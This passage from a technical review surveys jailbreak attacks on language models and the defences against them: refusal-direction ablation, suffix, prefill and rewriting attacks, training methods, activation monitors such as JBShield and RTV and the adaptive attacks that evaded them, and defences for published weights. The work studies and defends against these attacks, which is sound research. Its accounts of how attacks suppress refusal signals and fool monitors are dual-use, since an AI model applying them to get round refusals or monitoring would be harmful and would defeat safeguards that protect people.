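Training with ablation alone made the model immune to ablation but did not protect it against prefill attacks. Half of the GCG attacks also still succeeded, which seems inconsistent with treating ablation as the worst possible jailbreak. GCG succeeded about half the time after training with harmful openings alone, and almost never after training with both. This may be because a GCG suffix both lowers the refusal signal and gets the model to begin with words of agreement. A model trained against only one of these effects would still be vulnerable to the other.

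Training with ablation cut CodeAttack's success rate from 58.8 to 5.2 per cent. This is more surprising, because Chua and colleagues found that the attack lowers the harm signal as well as the refusal signal, which should leave a model that has learned to refuse without the refusal direction with little basis for refusing. The full method also reduced the attack's success rate to zero in Llama-2 7B and Gemma 7B. In Mistral 7B, the attack still succeeded 73.5 per cent of the time, compared with 77.5 per cent after ordinary refusal training.

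Only the Mistral result fits the prediction. The other models may keep more of the harm signal under CodeAttack than Chua's measurements suggest. They may also have learned to refuse requests in that unusual format, whatever their content. The tests for needless refusals would not reveal this because they consist of ordinary questions.

Xie and colleagues also varied the amount of ablation during training. The next table gives the results as percentages. All the models in it were also trained with harmful openings.

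| $p$ | Chance of ablation at each layer and token | Ablation succeeds | GCG succeeds | CodeAttack succeeds | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 77.7 | 50.0 | 46.7 | 20.0 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 79.7 | 34.0 | 14.0 | 22.0 |
| 0.3 | 9 | 73.5 | 22.0 | 0.8 | 23.5 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 28.5 |
| 0.7 | 49 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 40.5 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 49.5 |

Resisting jailbreak prompts took a lower $p$ than resisting ablation. At $p = 0.3$, CodeAttack almost never worked and GCG worked less than half as often as before, but ablation remained nearly as effective. This makes sense if prompts only weaken the refusal signal while ablation removes it, because a model could then resist prompts by tolerating a partial loss of the signal. Raising $p$ to 0.5 cut the success rate of ablation to 3.3 per cent and that of GCG to 2 per cent, while needless refusals rose by only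 5 percentage points. Raising it further mainly made the model refuse more harmless requests.

After training, erasing the original refusal direction in Llama-2 7B never worked, but erasing a direction computed from the trained model worked 36.9 per cent of the time. Refusal had partly moved to a new direction that an attacker with the weights could find. Jailbreak prompts rarely exploited this; GCG succeeded on 6 per cent of requests and CodeAttack on none.

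### Several independent refusal directions

Coalson and Hong aim for refusal that survives the loss of any one direction. They call this *fail-closed*, a term from safety engineering for a system that denies access when part of it breaks. Chat models are *fail-open*, because erasing one direction is enough to make them comply.

Their training repeats the same steps ten times. They find a direction that controls refusal in the current model, using the optimisation method of Wollschläger and colleagues. They add it to the directions from earlier rounds, erase all of them at once, and train the model to refuse harmful requests in that condition. If the columns of $Q_k$ are vectors of length one, at right angles to each other, that together span all $k$ directions found so far, the edited activation is

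$$h' = h - Q_kQ_k^{\mathsf T}h$$

This extends the ordinary ablation formula from a line to a space of $k$ dimensions. The model cannot use a direction it used before, so it has to learn another way to refuse. On harmless requests, the researchers erase nothing and penalise the model for departing from its original answers.

They tested five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The table gives their results as percentages averaged over the five models. AutoDAN evolves readable jailbreaks from hand-written templates, and FlipAttack disguises a request by scrambling the order of its words. The needless refusal rate is the share of 50 harmless but suspicious-looking XSTest questions that a model refused.

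| Training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | Human-written | Persuasion | FlipAttack | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 44.2 | 38.5 | 23.9 | 20.2 | 4.2 | 39.4 | 7.6 |
| Harmful openings | 17.3 | 12.9 | 12.1 | 6.6 | 1.2 | 16.5 | 41.2 |
| Latent adversarial | 2.0 | 0.1 | 9.3 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 38.8 |
| DeepRefusal | 6.3 | 1.2 | 10.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 40.4 |
| Fail-closed | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 5.0 | 20.4 |

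DeepRefusal adds ablation to training with harmful openings, so comparing those two rows gives a rough idea of what ablation contributes. GCG became much less successful, but PAIR's success rate hardly changed. The pattern is similar without Gemma 2 9B, on which training with harmful openings had little effect. This difference between the attacks would be expected if GCG's suffixes lower the refusal signal and PAIR's rewriting lowers the harm signal.

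Fail-closed training reduced PAIR's success rate to 4 per cent or less on every model, which the argument about routes does not predict. Forcing the model to find several ways to refuse may lead it to use traces of harm that remain after PAIR rewrites a request, though nobody has tested this. The method did worse against FlipAttack, which still succeeded on 21.5 per cent of requests to Gemma 2 9B. Averaged across all attacks and models, attacks succeeded 1.6 per cent of the time after fail-closed training. That was not clearly lower than the 2.1 per cent after latent adversarial training, which disturbs activations without targeting a refusal direction.

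Coalson and Hong describe the increase in needless refusals as minimal. They average XSTest with ordinary Alpaca instructions in their summary figure, and the models nearly always answered the Alpaca instructions. On XSTest alone, the average refusal rate rose from 7.6 to 20.4 per cent. The rate reached 54 per cent in Llama-2 7B but fell slightly in Qwen 2.5 14B.

The protection is weaker against attackers who keep trying. The researchers tested an attack that makes small random changes to a request until one version works. With up to 7,200 attempts per request, it succeeded on 14 per cent of requests to Llama-2 7B and 12 per cent of those to Gemma 2 2B. Without the training, the figures were 98 and 82 per cent.

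### How far prompts suppress the new directions

Coalson and Hong examined Llama-3 8B in more detail to check whether the trained models have several ways to refuse. Three of its ten directions, each added on its own, reduced compliance with harmless requests to below 10 per cent. With all ten erased, the model complied with only 1 per cent of harmful requests. In a comparison model, where each round of training erased only the newest direction, the figure was 97 per cent. The 1 per cent figure partly reflects direct training for this test, because the last round taught the model to refuse with all ten directions missing.

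On plain harmful requests, activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.07 to 0.08 with each of the first five directions, compared with at most 0.03 on harmless requests. Similarity with the other five was close to zero on all prompts, so what the model learned in those later rounds may not take the form of a direction.

The GCG jailbreak lowered the similarity with each of the first five directions by 10 to 15 per cent. The AutoDAN and PAIR jailbreaks lowered it by 53 to 58 per cent for the first two directions and by 25 to 45 per cent for the other three. In models without this training, jailbreaks lowered the similarity with the single refusal direction by up to 83 per cent.

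Coalson and Hong conclude that no attack suppresses all the directions at once. By their figures, though, each of these attacks weakened all five, but not enough to remove them. A 58 per cent fall from 0.075 leaves about 0.03, roughly the harmless level, while a 45 per cent fall leaves about 0.04, which is still above it. Under AutoDAN and PAIR, two of the directions may therefore have stopped distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones while the others continued to. The training seems to have made the refusal signal harder to remove by prompting, but these measurements do not show that the surviving directions caused the refusals.

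Another of their experiments gives better evidence that weakening the refusal signal causes the jailbreak to succeed. After Gemma 2 9B was trained with harmful openings, FlipAttack still succeeded on 82 per cent of requests, and it lowered the signal along the model's refusal direction by 96.4 per cent. When the researchers restored that signal while the model replied, the attack never succeeded. When they added a random vector of the same length instead, it still succeeded on 80 per cent of requests.

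This is close to the direct test missing from Arditi and colleagues' suffix experiments, because it restores the signal that the prompt removed. The result is evidence that ablation and at least one jailbreak share a causal route. Adding a refusal direction can cause refusals by itself, so the evidence would be stronger with a check on harmless requests in the same scrambled format. The test also covers only one attack on one model.

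Fail-closed training, which teaches a model several ways to refuse, sometimes helps it to refuse even after its reply has begun to comply, although the training includes no such replies. After this training, prefill attacks succeeded on at most 5.5 per cent of requests in both Gemma models and Qwen. In Llama-3 8B they succeeded on 83.5 to 87.5 per cent, as would be expected given what the training leaves out.

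### Coupling harm and refusal

Chua and colleagues take a different approach in their training method, HARC. They do not erase anything. Since some jailbreaks lower the refusal signal and others the harm signal, they train the model so that harmful requests raise both. For a harmful request, part of the loss is

$$L = \max(0,\ m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\ m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

where $p_{\text{harm}}$ is the cosine similarity with the harm direction at the end of the instruction, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the similarity with the refusal direction just before the reply, and $m$ is a target level. Suppose $m$ is 0.5 and a request has a harm signal of 0.6 and a refusal signal of 0.1. The loss is 0 + 0.4, and training pushes the refusal signal up. For harmless requests, a similar loss pushes both signals down to zero or below.

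Training applies the same kind of loss to the first 32 tokens of the reply. It also teaches the model to write refusals and to keep its original answers to harmless requests. The formula adds two separate penalties, so it doesn't directly make one signal depend on the other. Any link between the signals has to emerge from training on many requests that raise both.

If the method works as intended, it should protect against attacks that leave one of the two signals in place, such as role-play and PAIR, but not against CodeAttack, which lowers both. The table compares its results, in per cent, with those of ordinary refusal training on the same data. "Nested fiction" is DeepInception, a jailbreak that places the request inside stories within stories.

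| Model and training | PAIR | Persuasion | Nested fiction | CodeAttack | Needless refusals (XSTest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B, none added | 47.0 | 65.5 | 24.5 | 35.0 | 10.9 |
| Refusal training | 4.7 | 3.7 | 9.0 | 45.5 | 23.9 |
| HARC | 6.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 29.0 | 3.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, none added | 74.8 | 72.8 | 63.7 | 41.7 | 9.1 |
| Refusal training | 15.7 | 27.5 | 9.0 | 50.5 | 33.9 |
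| HARC | 14.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 34.0 | 2.6 |

As predicted, HARC stopped most of the attacks other than CodeAttack, which succeeded nearly as often as before. However, much of the protection does not depend on coupling, because ordinary refusal training did about as well against PAIR in both models and against persuasion in Llama. HARC's clearest advantage is that it reduced needless refusals on XSTest, whereas ordinary training increased them.

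Internal measurements are consistent with this. After training, role-play and PAIR prompts raised both signals, much as plain harmful requests do, while CodeAttack prompts still resembled harmless ones. In Llama-3.1 70B, HARC cut CodeAttack's success rate from 68.8 to 24.2 per cent and reduced the rate for each of the other attacks to below 1 per cent.

Chua and colleagues argue that the loss can only strengthen a signal that is already present, because its gradient almost vanishes when an activation is at right angles to the direction. The mathematics points the other way. For an activation $h$ with cosine similarity $p$ to a direction, the gradient of $p$ has length

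$$\frac{\sqrt{1-p^2}}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

which is largest when $p$ is zero. A likelier reason is that the training data did not include requests disguised as code, and that what the model learned from plain requests did not carry over to them. In that case, adding such prompts to the training data might help more than changing the loss. The researchers themselves suggest including them when computing the directions.

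HARC was not tested against attacks designed specifically to defeat it. The comparison also leaves out suffix and prefill attacks, so it covers only some of the attacks a defender would face.

### Resisting ablation without resisting prompts, and the reverse

If ablation were a good stand-in for jailbreak prompts, models that resist one should resist the other. Coalson and Hong measured resistance to both on the same models. The table gives their results for Llama-3 8B, in per cent. The two ablation columns use directions recomputed from each trained model. "Continuous adversarial" training perturbs the token embeddings.

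| Training | Ablation, difference of means | Ablation, optimised direction | Average of six prompt attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 92.0 | 93.0 | 10.9 |
| Harmful openings | 2.0 | 16.0 | 2.2 |
| Continuous adversarial | 0.0 | 13.5 | 3.0 |
| Latent adversarial | 51.5 | 23.5 | 2.0 |
| DeepRefusal | 16.0 | 37.5 | 1.8 |
| Fail-closed | 0.0 | 17.0 | 0.5 |

Every kind of training made models more resistant to both ablation and jailbreak prompts, but among the trained models, resistance to one was only weakly related to resistance to the other. After latent adversarial training, ablation still worked on about half of the requests, while prompts rarely worked. In tests by Xie and colleagues, ablation succeeded on 91 per cent of requests to a Llama-3 model with latent adversarial training, compared with 2 per cent for GCG and none for prefill. A model can therefore resist many text attacks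 while its refusals still depend on one direction.

The models trained with harmful openings and with disturbed embeddings resisted ablation, though neither was trained against it. They also refused 74 and 82 per cent of the harmless XSTest questions, so part of their resistance may come from a tendency to refuse almost anything that looks suspicious. Resistance also depends on the details of training. When Xie's version of training with harmful openings was applied to the same base model, ablation still succeeded on 77.7 per cent of requests.

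Of these five trained models, the one given continuous adversarial training tied for first in resistance to ablation of the difference of means but came last in resistance to jailbreak prompts, mainly because PAIR still succeeded on 15.5 per cent of requests.

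## Internal monitors and the protection of published weights

Whether a model's resistance to ablation matters depends on who holds the weights. A company that hosts a model can read its activations while it runs and block a reply, and customers cannot edit the weights. Someone who downloads published weights can edit them and choose which safeguards to run, so published models need different defences from hosted ones.

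### What an internal monitor reads

An internal monitor is a program that reads a model's activations on each prompt and raises an alarm if they look suspicious. The simplest kind is a probe with a threshold. It needs little extra computation, because the model computes the activations anyway. It also doesn't depend on the model refusing, so it can still raise the alarm when the model represents a request as harmful but is about to answer it.

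A prefill attack adds text after the prompt, so it cannot change what a monitor reads there. Kwon's probe flagged every harmful request under a prefill attack and none of the ordinary instructions. Kwon points out that this result only measures how well the probe separates harmful from harmless requests, since the probe's input is the same with and without the attack. For the same reason, a prefill cannot affect filters that read the prompt's text.

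The perfect score also depends on familiar wording. The probe's average score was 0.97 on harmful requests from the source used in training, but 0.49 on harmful requests from XSTest. It also raised false alarms on 12 per cent of XSTest's harmless questions, which are worded to sound harmful. When Kwon trained the probe on a wider mix of harmful requests, it caught more harmful requests, but false alarms on the harmless questions rose to 64 per cent.

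A jailbreak that changes the prompt can also change the monitor's reading, and how easily it does so depends on which token the monitor reads. A suffix cannot affect the tokens before it, so a monitor that read the last token of the request itself would be as safe from suffixes as Kwon's probe is from prefills. But the monitor would have to know where the request ended, and an attacker could put text in front of the request instead.

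### A detector that failed under adaptive attack

JBShield is a detector that checks for two signals at the last token of the prompt. The "toxic" direction separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, and the "jailbreak" direction separates jailbreak prompts from the same requests without the jailbreak. JBShield flags a prompt only if both scores are above their thresholds, so it suits jailbreaks that leave the harm signal in place. A plain harmful request should raise only the first score and so should not be flagged, but the model can refuse that request unaided.

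JBShield's developers reported that no adversarial suffix succeeded against it on Llama-3 8B, even when the attack targeted the detector's signals. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) retested it against an *adaptive* attacker, one who knows the defence and designs the attack around it. Their attacker had full access to the model and the detector. Across the five main configurations, an average of 46.2 per cent of the suffixes evaded detection and produced a harmful reply, rising to 53.4 per cent in the strongest.

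These are shares of the suffixes the attack produced. In the strongest configuration, the attack produced no suffix for 12 of the 100 requests, so it succeeded on about 47 of the 100. Success rates still ranged from 43.6 to 64.1 per cent after JBShield was recalibrated with more or fewer examples. JBShield's second component adjusts the activations to restore refusal. With that component running, up to 30.7 per cent of the suffixes succeeded in the main tests.

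They also found that suffixes designed only to lower the refusal signal mostly failed against JBShield. In the main test, the detector flagged more than nine in ten, and only 6.1 per cent succeeded. A prompt can therefore weaken refusal and still leave a signal of harm that a monitor can detect. This is a little surprising, because JBShield's toxic direction and the refusal direction both come from comparing harmful with harmless prompts at the last token. The readings may have differed because they came from different layers.

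The adaptive results are a worst case for a hosted service, because the attacker needed the model's activations and the detector's settings, which a customer does not have.

### Reading several layers at once

At layer 18, the suffixes that defeated JBShield had a similarity to the refusal direction between the usual values for harmless and harmful prompts. By layer 32, the last layer, it had moved towards the harmful side. The attack changed the signal in one part of the network but did not control it in the rest, whereas ablation removes it everywhere.

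Derya and Sunar built a replacement detector, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), to look for such patterns. It measures the cosine similarity with the refusal direction at three layers and the last five tokens, which gives 15 numbers for each prompt. It then calculates how far these numbers are from those of a typical harmless prompt and a typical harmful one, using the *Mahalanobis distance*:

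$$d(x) = \sqrt{(f(x)-\mu)^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f(x)-\mu)}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the list of 15 numbers, $\mu$ is the group's average, and $\Sigma$ describes how much the numbers vary within the group and how they vary together. With a single number, the distance is the number of standard deviations from the average. If harmless prompts average 0.1 and harmful ones 0.5, both with a standard deviation of 0.05, a prompt at 0.3 is four standard deviations from each average. A monitor that flagged only high values might let it through, but RTV flags any prompt far from both groups.

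RTV needs no examples of jailbreaks. With its threshold set for a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, it flagged all 164 suffix prompts that Derya and Sunar had designed to evade JBShield. With the threshold set for 1 per cent, it flagged 81.1 per cent of them. It matched or beat JBShield on most other kinds of jailbreak, but did worse on some important ones. The table gives detection rates in per cent, with RTV at the 5 per cent setting. Base64 encodes text as letters, digits and symbols.

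| Attack | JBShield | RTV |
|---|---|---|
| Suffixes designed to evade JBShield | About 0 | 100 |
| GCG suffixes | 98 | 88 |
| AutoDAN | 97 | 72 |
| PAIR | 77 | 58 |
| Requests encoded in Base64 | 97 | 100 |

JBShield had an advantage on the standard attacks because its developers calibrate it separately for each kind of attack, using 30 examples. PAIR was hard for both detectors. Derya and Sunar suggest that its rewritten prompts resemble harmless ones inside the model, which fits Chua and colleagues' finding that PAIR lowers the harm signal. But RTV would also miss a PAIR prompt that looked like a plain harmful request, since it only flags prompts that resemble neither harmless prompts nor plain harmful requests.

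The researchers then attacked RTV with full knowledge of how it works. The best attack succeeded on 7 of 100 requests and took about 13 times as many steps as the attack on JBShield. Most attempts ran close to the limit of 600 steps, but the successful ones took 181 on average, which suggests that allowing more steps would not help an attacker much.

The attacker's suffix must both lower the refusal signal and make the readings look harmless, and Derya and Sunar attribute the low success rate to a conflict between these aims. This explanation is doubtful because harmless prompts normally have a low refusal signal, so the two aims should mostly agree. The paper defines the direction as harmful minus harmless but reports higher values for harmless prompts, so a sign may have been reversed. If the conflict isn't real, the 7 per cent success rate may reflect the limits of this search more than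 a lasting strength of the detector.

False alarms are also a serious problem when jailbreaks are rare. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 prompts are jailbreaks. A detector that catches all of them with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate also flags 4,995 other prompts, so only about 2 per cent of its alarms are correct. At a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, RTV would catch about 81 of the jailbreaks and raise 999 false alarms.

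All of these tests used Llama-3 8B and attacks made through the prompt text. Derya and Sunar note that Bailey and others had earlier evaded similar detectors by changing the token embeddings directly. A customer who can only type prompts cannot do that, but the result is a reason to be cautious about how much any such detector can guarantee.

### Adding refusal only when a probe fires

When a monitor raises an alarm, the service could send a fixed refusal message. Bosco and Srinivasan instead use the alarm to switch on activation addition. A probe scores once how harmful the prompt looks, and if the score is high enough, the software adds the refusal direction throughout the reply. This is roughly the reverse of ablation.

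Their main test model was Falcon-Mamba 7B, a *state-space model*, which carries information from token to token in a running summary instead of using attention as a transformer does. The table shows the percentage success rates of three kinds of jailbreak. Prefix injection is a prompt that dictates an agreeable opening for the reply.

| Jailbreak | No defence | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix injection | 98.0 | 5.0 |
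| Fictional framing | 87.0 | 16.5 |
| Role-play | 81.5 | 30.0 |

The gate also worked on transformers, at least against prefix injection. It lowered the attack's success rate from 98 to 14 per cent on Mistral 7B and from 25 per cent to zero on Llama-3.1 8B. In both models, the probe fired on every harmful prompt in the test and on none of the benign ones.

The probe keeps the gate from causing too many needless refusals. On harmless XSTest questions, Falcon-Mamba refused 12 per cent of the time with or without the gate, but 86 per cent when the researchers added the direction on every prompt. This test was easy for the probe, because they had trained it on questions of the same kind. On OR-Bench-hard, another set of harmless prompts that sound harmful, the probe wrongly flagged 21 per cent, and the gate raised needless refusals from 32.5 to 46.3 per cent. The rise was smaller than 21 points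 because the model would have refused some of the flagged prompts anyway.

Bosco and Srinivasan also used the same probe to trigger a fixed refusal message. This stopped the same attacks and produced needless refusals at nearly the same rate, 47.5 per cent. Steering therefore gave no extra protection, and they present the gate as a test of what the direction does, not as a better defence. Against role-play, steering may be worse than a fixed message. Role-play attacks succeeded 30 per cent of the time whether the researchers steered every prompt or only flagged ones, which suggests that the probe was firing but the steering was too weak. Many of the steered replies opened with a disclaimer, and some of those went on to comply, which a fixed message would not do.

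The defence depends heavily on the probe. When an attacker optimised suffixes against the system on Falcon-Mamba, the probe still flagged all 100 prompts, and only 1 per cent of the attacks succeeded. On a transformer, a similar attack raised the success rate from 3.7 to 15.3 per cent. The probe for another model, RWKV-6, flagged every plain harmful request but missed them all when the researchers put them inside a well-known role-play prompt.

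Probes can also respond to a jailbreak template rather than to the request inside it. One version, trained only on plain prompts, flagged every harmless request placed in such a template. Adding examples of harmless requests in jailbreak templates to the training data fixed this in most of the models.

A developer may not need to build each probe from scratch. Bosco and Srinivasan used a rotation to carry a harm direction from Llama to Falcon-Mamba, much as Chang and colleagues did with refusal directions between models. With few labelled examples for the new model, the transferred direction caught 74.2 per cent of harmful prompts from an unfamiliar category, at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. A direction computed from those examples alone caught 62.8 per cent.

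### Why published weights need other defences

None of these monitors protects a model whose weights are public. A monitor is separate software that runs alongside the model, so anyone who downloads the weights can leave it out, along with the gate, text filters and limits on how many prompts a user can send. They can also edit refusal out of the weights, test the result and try again, and nobody can cut off their access. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) reports that thousands of models edited to remove refusals are already available online.

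Any lasting protection has to be part of the weights. One approach is to train refusals that survive ablation. To erase a refusal direction, attackers must first find it, usually by subtracting average activations. Three defences from 2026 take another approach by making that subtraction less useful.

### Making harmful and harmless activations overlap

Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, fine-tune a model so that harmful and harmless prompts have similar projections onto the difference-of-means direction. They measure how well the direction separates the groups by

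$$d = \frac{(\bar p_{\text{harmful}} - \bar p_{\text{harmless}})^2}{\operatorname{Var}(p_{\text{harmful}}) + \operatorname{Var}(p_{\text{harmless}})}$$

where $p$ is a prompt's projection, $\bar p$ is a group's average and Var is its variance. Suppose the averages are 4.8 and 1.0 and both variances are 1. Then $d$ is 3.8²/2, or about 7.2. If training moves the averages to 3.0 and 2.6, $d$ falls to 0.08. The model can't cheat by making all its activations smaller, because that shrinks the top and bottom of the fraction equally.

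Training could easily make the groups overlap by removing the model's distinction between harmful and harmless requests, but the model would then stop refusing. The training therefore also rewards the model for keeping its original refusals and its original answers to harmless requests, and for refusing after an agreeable opening. Brugere and colleagues infer that refusal must depend on some structure that erasing the estimated direction does not remove.

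Brugere and colleagues compared INSEP with six other defences on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Four of the five attacks edited the weights to remove refusal, and the fifth was a prefill. INSEP had the best average on a composite score that combines resistance to attack with the quality of the replies. They included quality because a broken model that writes nonsense would otherwise look safe. They report that the models remained useful. This ranking is limited evidence, because a defence can come first even when many attacks succeed.

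The attacker in these tests recomputed the direction from new prompts after the defence was applied, and chose the settings that worked best without making the replies incoherent. The tests were demanding, but they used existing attacks, none of which was designed to defeat INSEP.

INSEP could make monitoring harder for developers who also run a hosted version of the same model. A monitor that relies on the refusal direction works only if harmful and harmless prompts differ along it, and INSEP trains that difference away. A probe might still tell the prompts apart elsewhere in the activations.

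### Decoy directions

Decoy Direction Optimization (DDO), the method of Muhamed, Diab and Smith, leaves the refusal signal alone and adds a larger, misleading one. It takes over a small number of neurons that contribute little to the model's output. When the refusal signal is strong, these neurons write a large vector into the residual stream, at right angles to the refusal direction. If $a$ is the strength of the refusal signal, the size of the decoy is proportional to

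$$g(a) = \beta a^2\,\sigma(\beta a)$$

where $\beta$ is a constant and $\sigma$ is a smooth switch that rises from 0 to 1. With $\beta = 1$, a harmful prompt with a signal of 4.8 gives a value of about 22.9, and a harmless prompt with a signal of 1.0 gives about 0.7. The two prompts then differ by 3.8 along the refusal direction and by about 22 along the decoy. An attacker who subtracts one from the other gets a vector that mostly points along the decoy, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.17 to the refusal direction.

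Muhamed and colleagues prove a limit on this overlap, but a small overlap cannot fully explain the protection. Erasing a difference of means makes the two groups' averages identical at the layer and token where the attacker computed it, with or without a decoy. The protection must also depend on how prompts vary around the average, or on what other layers do. The method works in either case, because it simulates ablation while it adjusts the decoys and keeps the ones that leave the model's output unchanged.

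On Llama-3 8B, DDO cut the success rate of ordinary ablation from 85 to 1.8 per cent. When an automated search tried 200 different weight edits, the best one succeeded 18 per cent of the time, compared with 88.7 per cent without the defence. With DDO, ordinary ablation succeeded less than 10 per cent of the time in all six model families tested. One optimisation run takes about two minutes on a single graphics processor, and the defended model runs as fast as the original.

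Unlike the other two defences, DDO was tested against an attacker who knows the method and can adapt to it. Muhamed and colleagues assume that this attacker has no copy of the original weights and does no fine-tuning. When the attacker estimated and erased further directions one after another, the attack's success rate reached 65 per cent. The same attack reached 58 per cent against the best defence based on training, so neither defence protected the model well.

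The defended model continued to answer harmless requests. Under the adaptive attack, it scored at least 5.82 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality, which suggests that the attacker ends up with a model that still works. Because the score reflects both the defence and the attack, it doesn't measure how much the defence alone lowers quality.

### Refusal aliases

The third defence, AMRA, replaces the refusal signal with a code that only the model's own layers can interpret. Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, edits the matrices that write to the residual stream so that they write a small random vector, the alias, in place of the refusal component. A second set of edits corrects the matrices that read from the stream, so that they respond to the alias much as they did to the original signal. The edit to a writing matrix $W$ is

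$$\tilde W = W + (A - R)^{\mathsf T} R\,W$$

where the rows of $R$ are the refusal directions and the rows of $A$ are their aliases. Suppose there is one refusal direction, (1, 0), with the alias (0.01, 0.02), and that the matrix would normally write (5, 2). The edit subtracts the refusal component, 5 × (1, 0), and adds 5 × (0.01, 0.02), so the matrix now writes (0.05, 2.1). Almost nothing is left along the refusal direction for an attacker to find.

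The table gives Truong's results without and with AMRA. A higher refusal score means a stronger tendency to refuse. The other two rows are percentages of correct answers, measured before any attack.

| | Llama-3 8B | Gemma-2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal score after ablation | 5.69 → 7.85 | −16.01 → −1.31 |
| MMLU | 69.1 → 68.8 | 74.1 → 69.3 |
| GSM8K | 70.2 → 68.8 | 56.2 → 33.6 |

The gains of 2.16 and 14.70 are points on the refusal score, not percentages. Gemma's score is still negative after the larger gain, whereas it was about 7 before ablation, so the attack still removed much of the model's refusal. The defence also reduced Gemma's accuracy on school maths by two-fifths, which Truong attributes to the more extensive edits used on that model.

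Llama lost little ability, but the attack on it seems to have been weak even without a defence, lowering its refusal score only from 10.03 to 5.69. By contrast, ablation succeeded on 85 per cent of requests to the undefended Llama-3 8B in the tests by Muhamed and colleagues. AMRA's smaller gain may therefore be little evidence of how it would do against a stronger attack. Truong recomputed the refusal direction after applying the defence, but otherwise used the standard attack and did not try to undo the aliases.

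### Limits common to the three defences

DDO has the strongest published evidence of the three because it was tested against an attacker who knew about it, though that attacker often succeeded. INSEP outranked six defences, including AMRA but not DDO, so there is no direct comparison between INSEP and DDO, the two leading methods.

All three defences fail if the original weights are already public, because an attacker can edit those instead. The models in these studies are public, so the results can help protect future releases but not existing ones. None of the three studies tests fine-tuning on harmful examples. Arditi and colleagues found that a few hundred such examples can remove most refusals from an undefended model, so an attacker willing to do a little training might get around a defence that only makes the refusal direction hard to find.

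### What refusal training has to withstand

Refusal training for a hosted model has to withstand prompt attacks, including those from people who reword their prompts after each failure. It doesn't have to stop every attack, because a monitor can catch some of the rest. It also doesn't have to withstand ablation, because customers cannot perform it. Latent adversarial training stopped most prompt attacks in Coalson and Hong's tests but left the model open to ablation, so it could be good enough for a hosted service as long as the weights do not leak.

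Refusal is much harder to protect when a model's weights are published, because an attacker can choose whichever method is easiest. Resistance to one method does little good if another still works, so the model has to withstand jailbreak prompts, quick edits meant to remove refusal, prefills and fine-tuning, all without help from a monitor.

Researchers who remove refusal from a published model do what an attacker could do with the same file. Their success is direct evidence of risk, although the amount of harm also depends on how useful the model's answers are. The same experiment is weaker evidence about a closed service. For the finding to carry over, the closed model would have to depend on a similar direction, and some prompt would have to weaken that direction enough. An attacker would also have to find that prompt without seeing the activations and get it past any monitor.

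Some white-box results are closer to the hosted case. Derya and Sunar needed access to the model's internals to create their suffixes, but the finished suffixes are text that anyone could send. If a company hosts a model whose weights are also public, an attacker can prepare a suffix on a private copy and lacks only the details of the monitor. Against a fully closed model, a suffix created on another model would also have to transfer to it.

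A failed white-box attack is not much reassurance for a closed service either. The model that Xie and colleagues trained with ablation alone resisted ablation completely, but prefill attacks still worked on it. A service that lets customers write the start of the reply would be exposed to such attacks even if its model resisted editing well.
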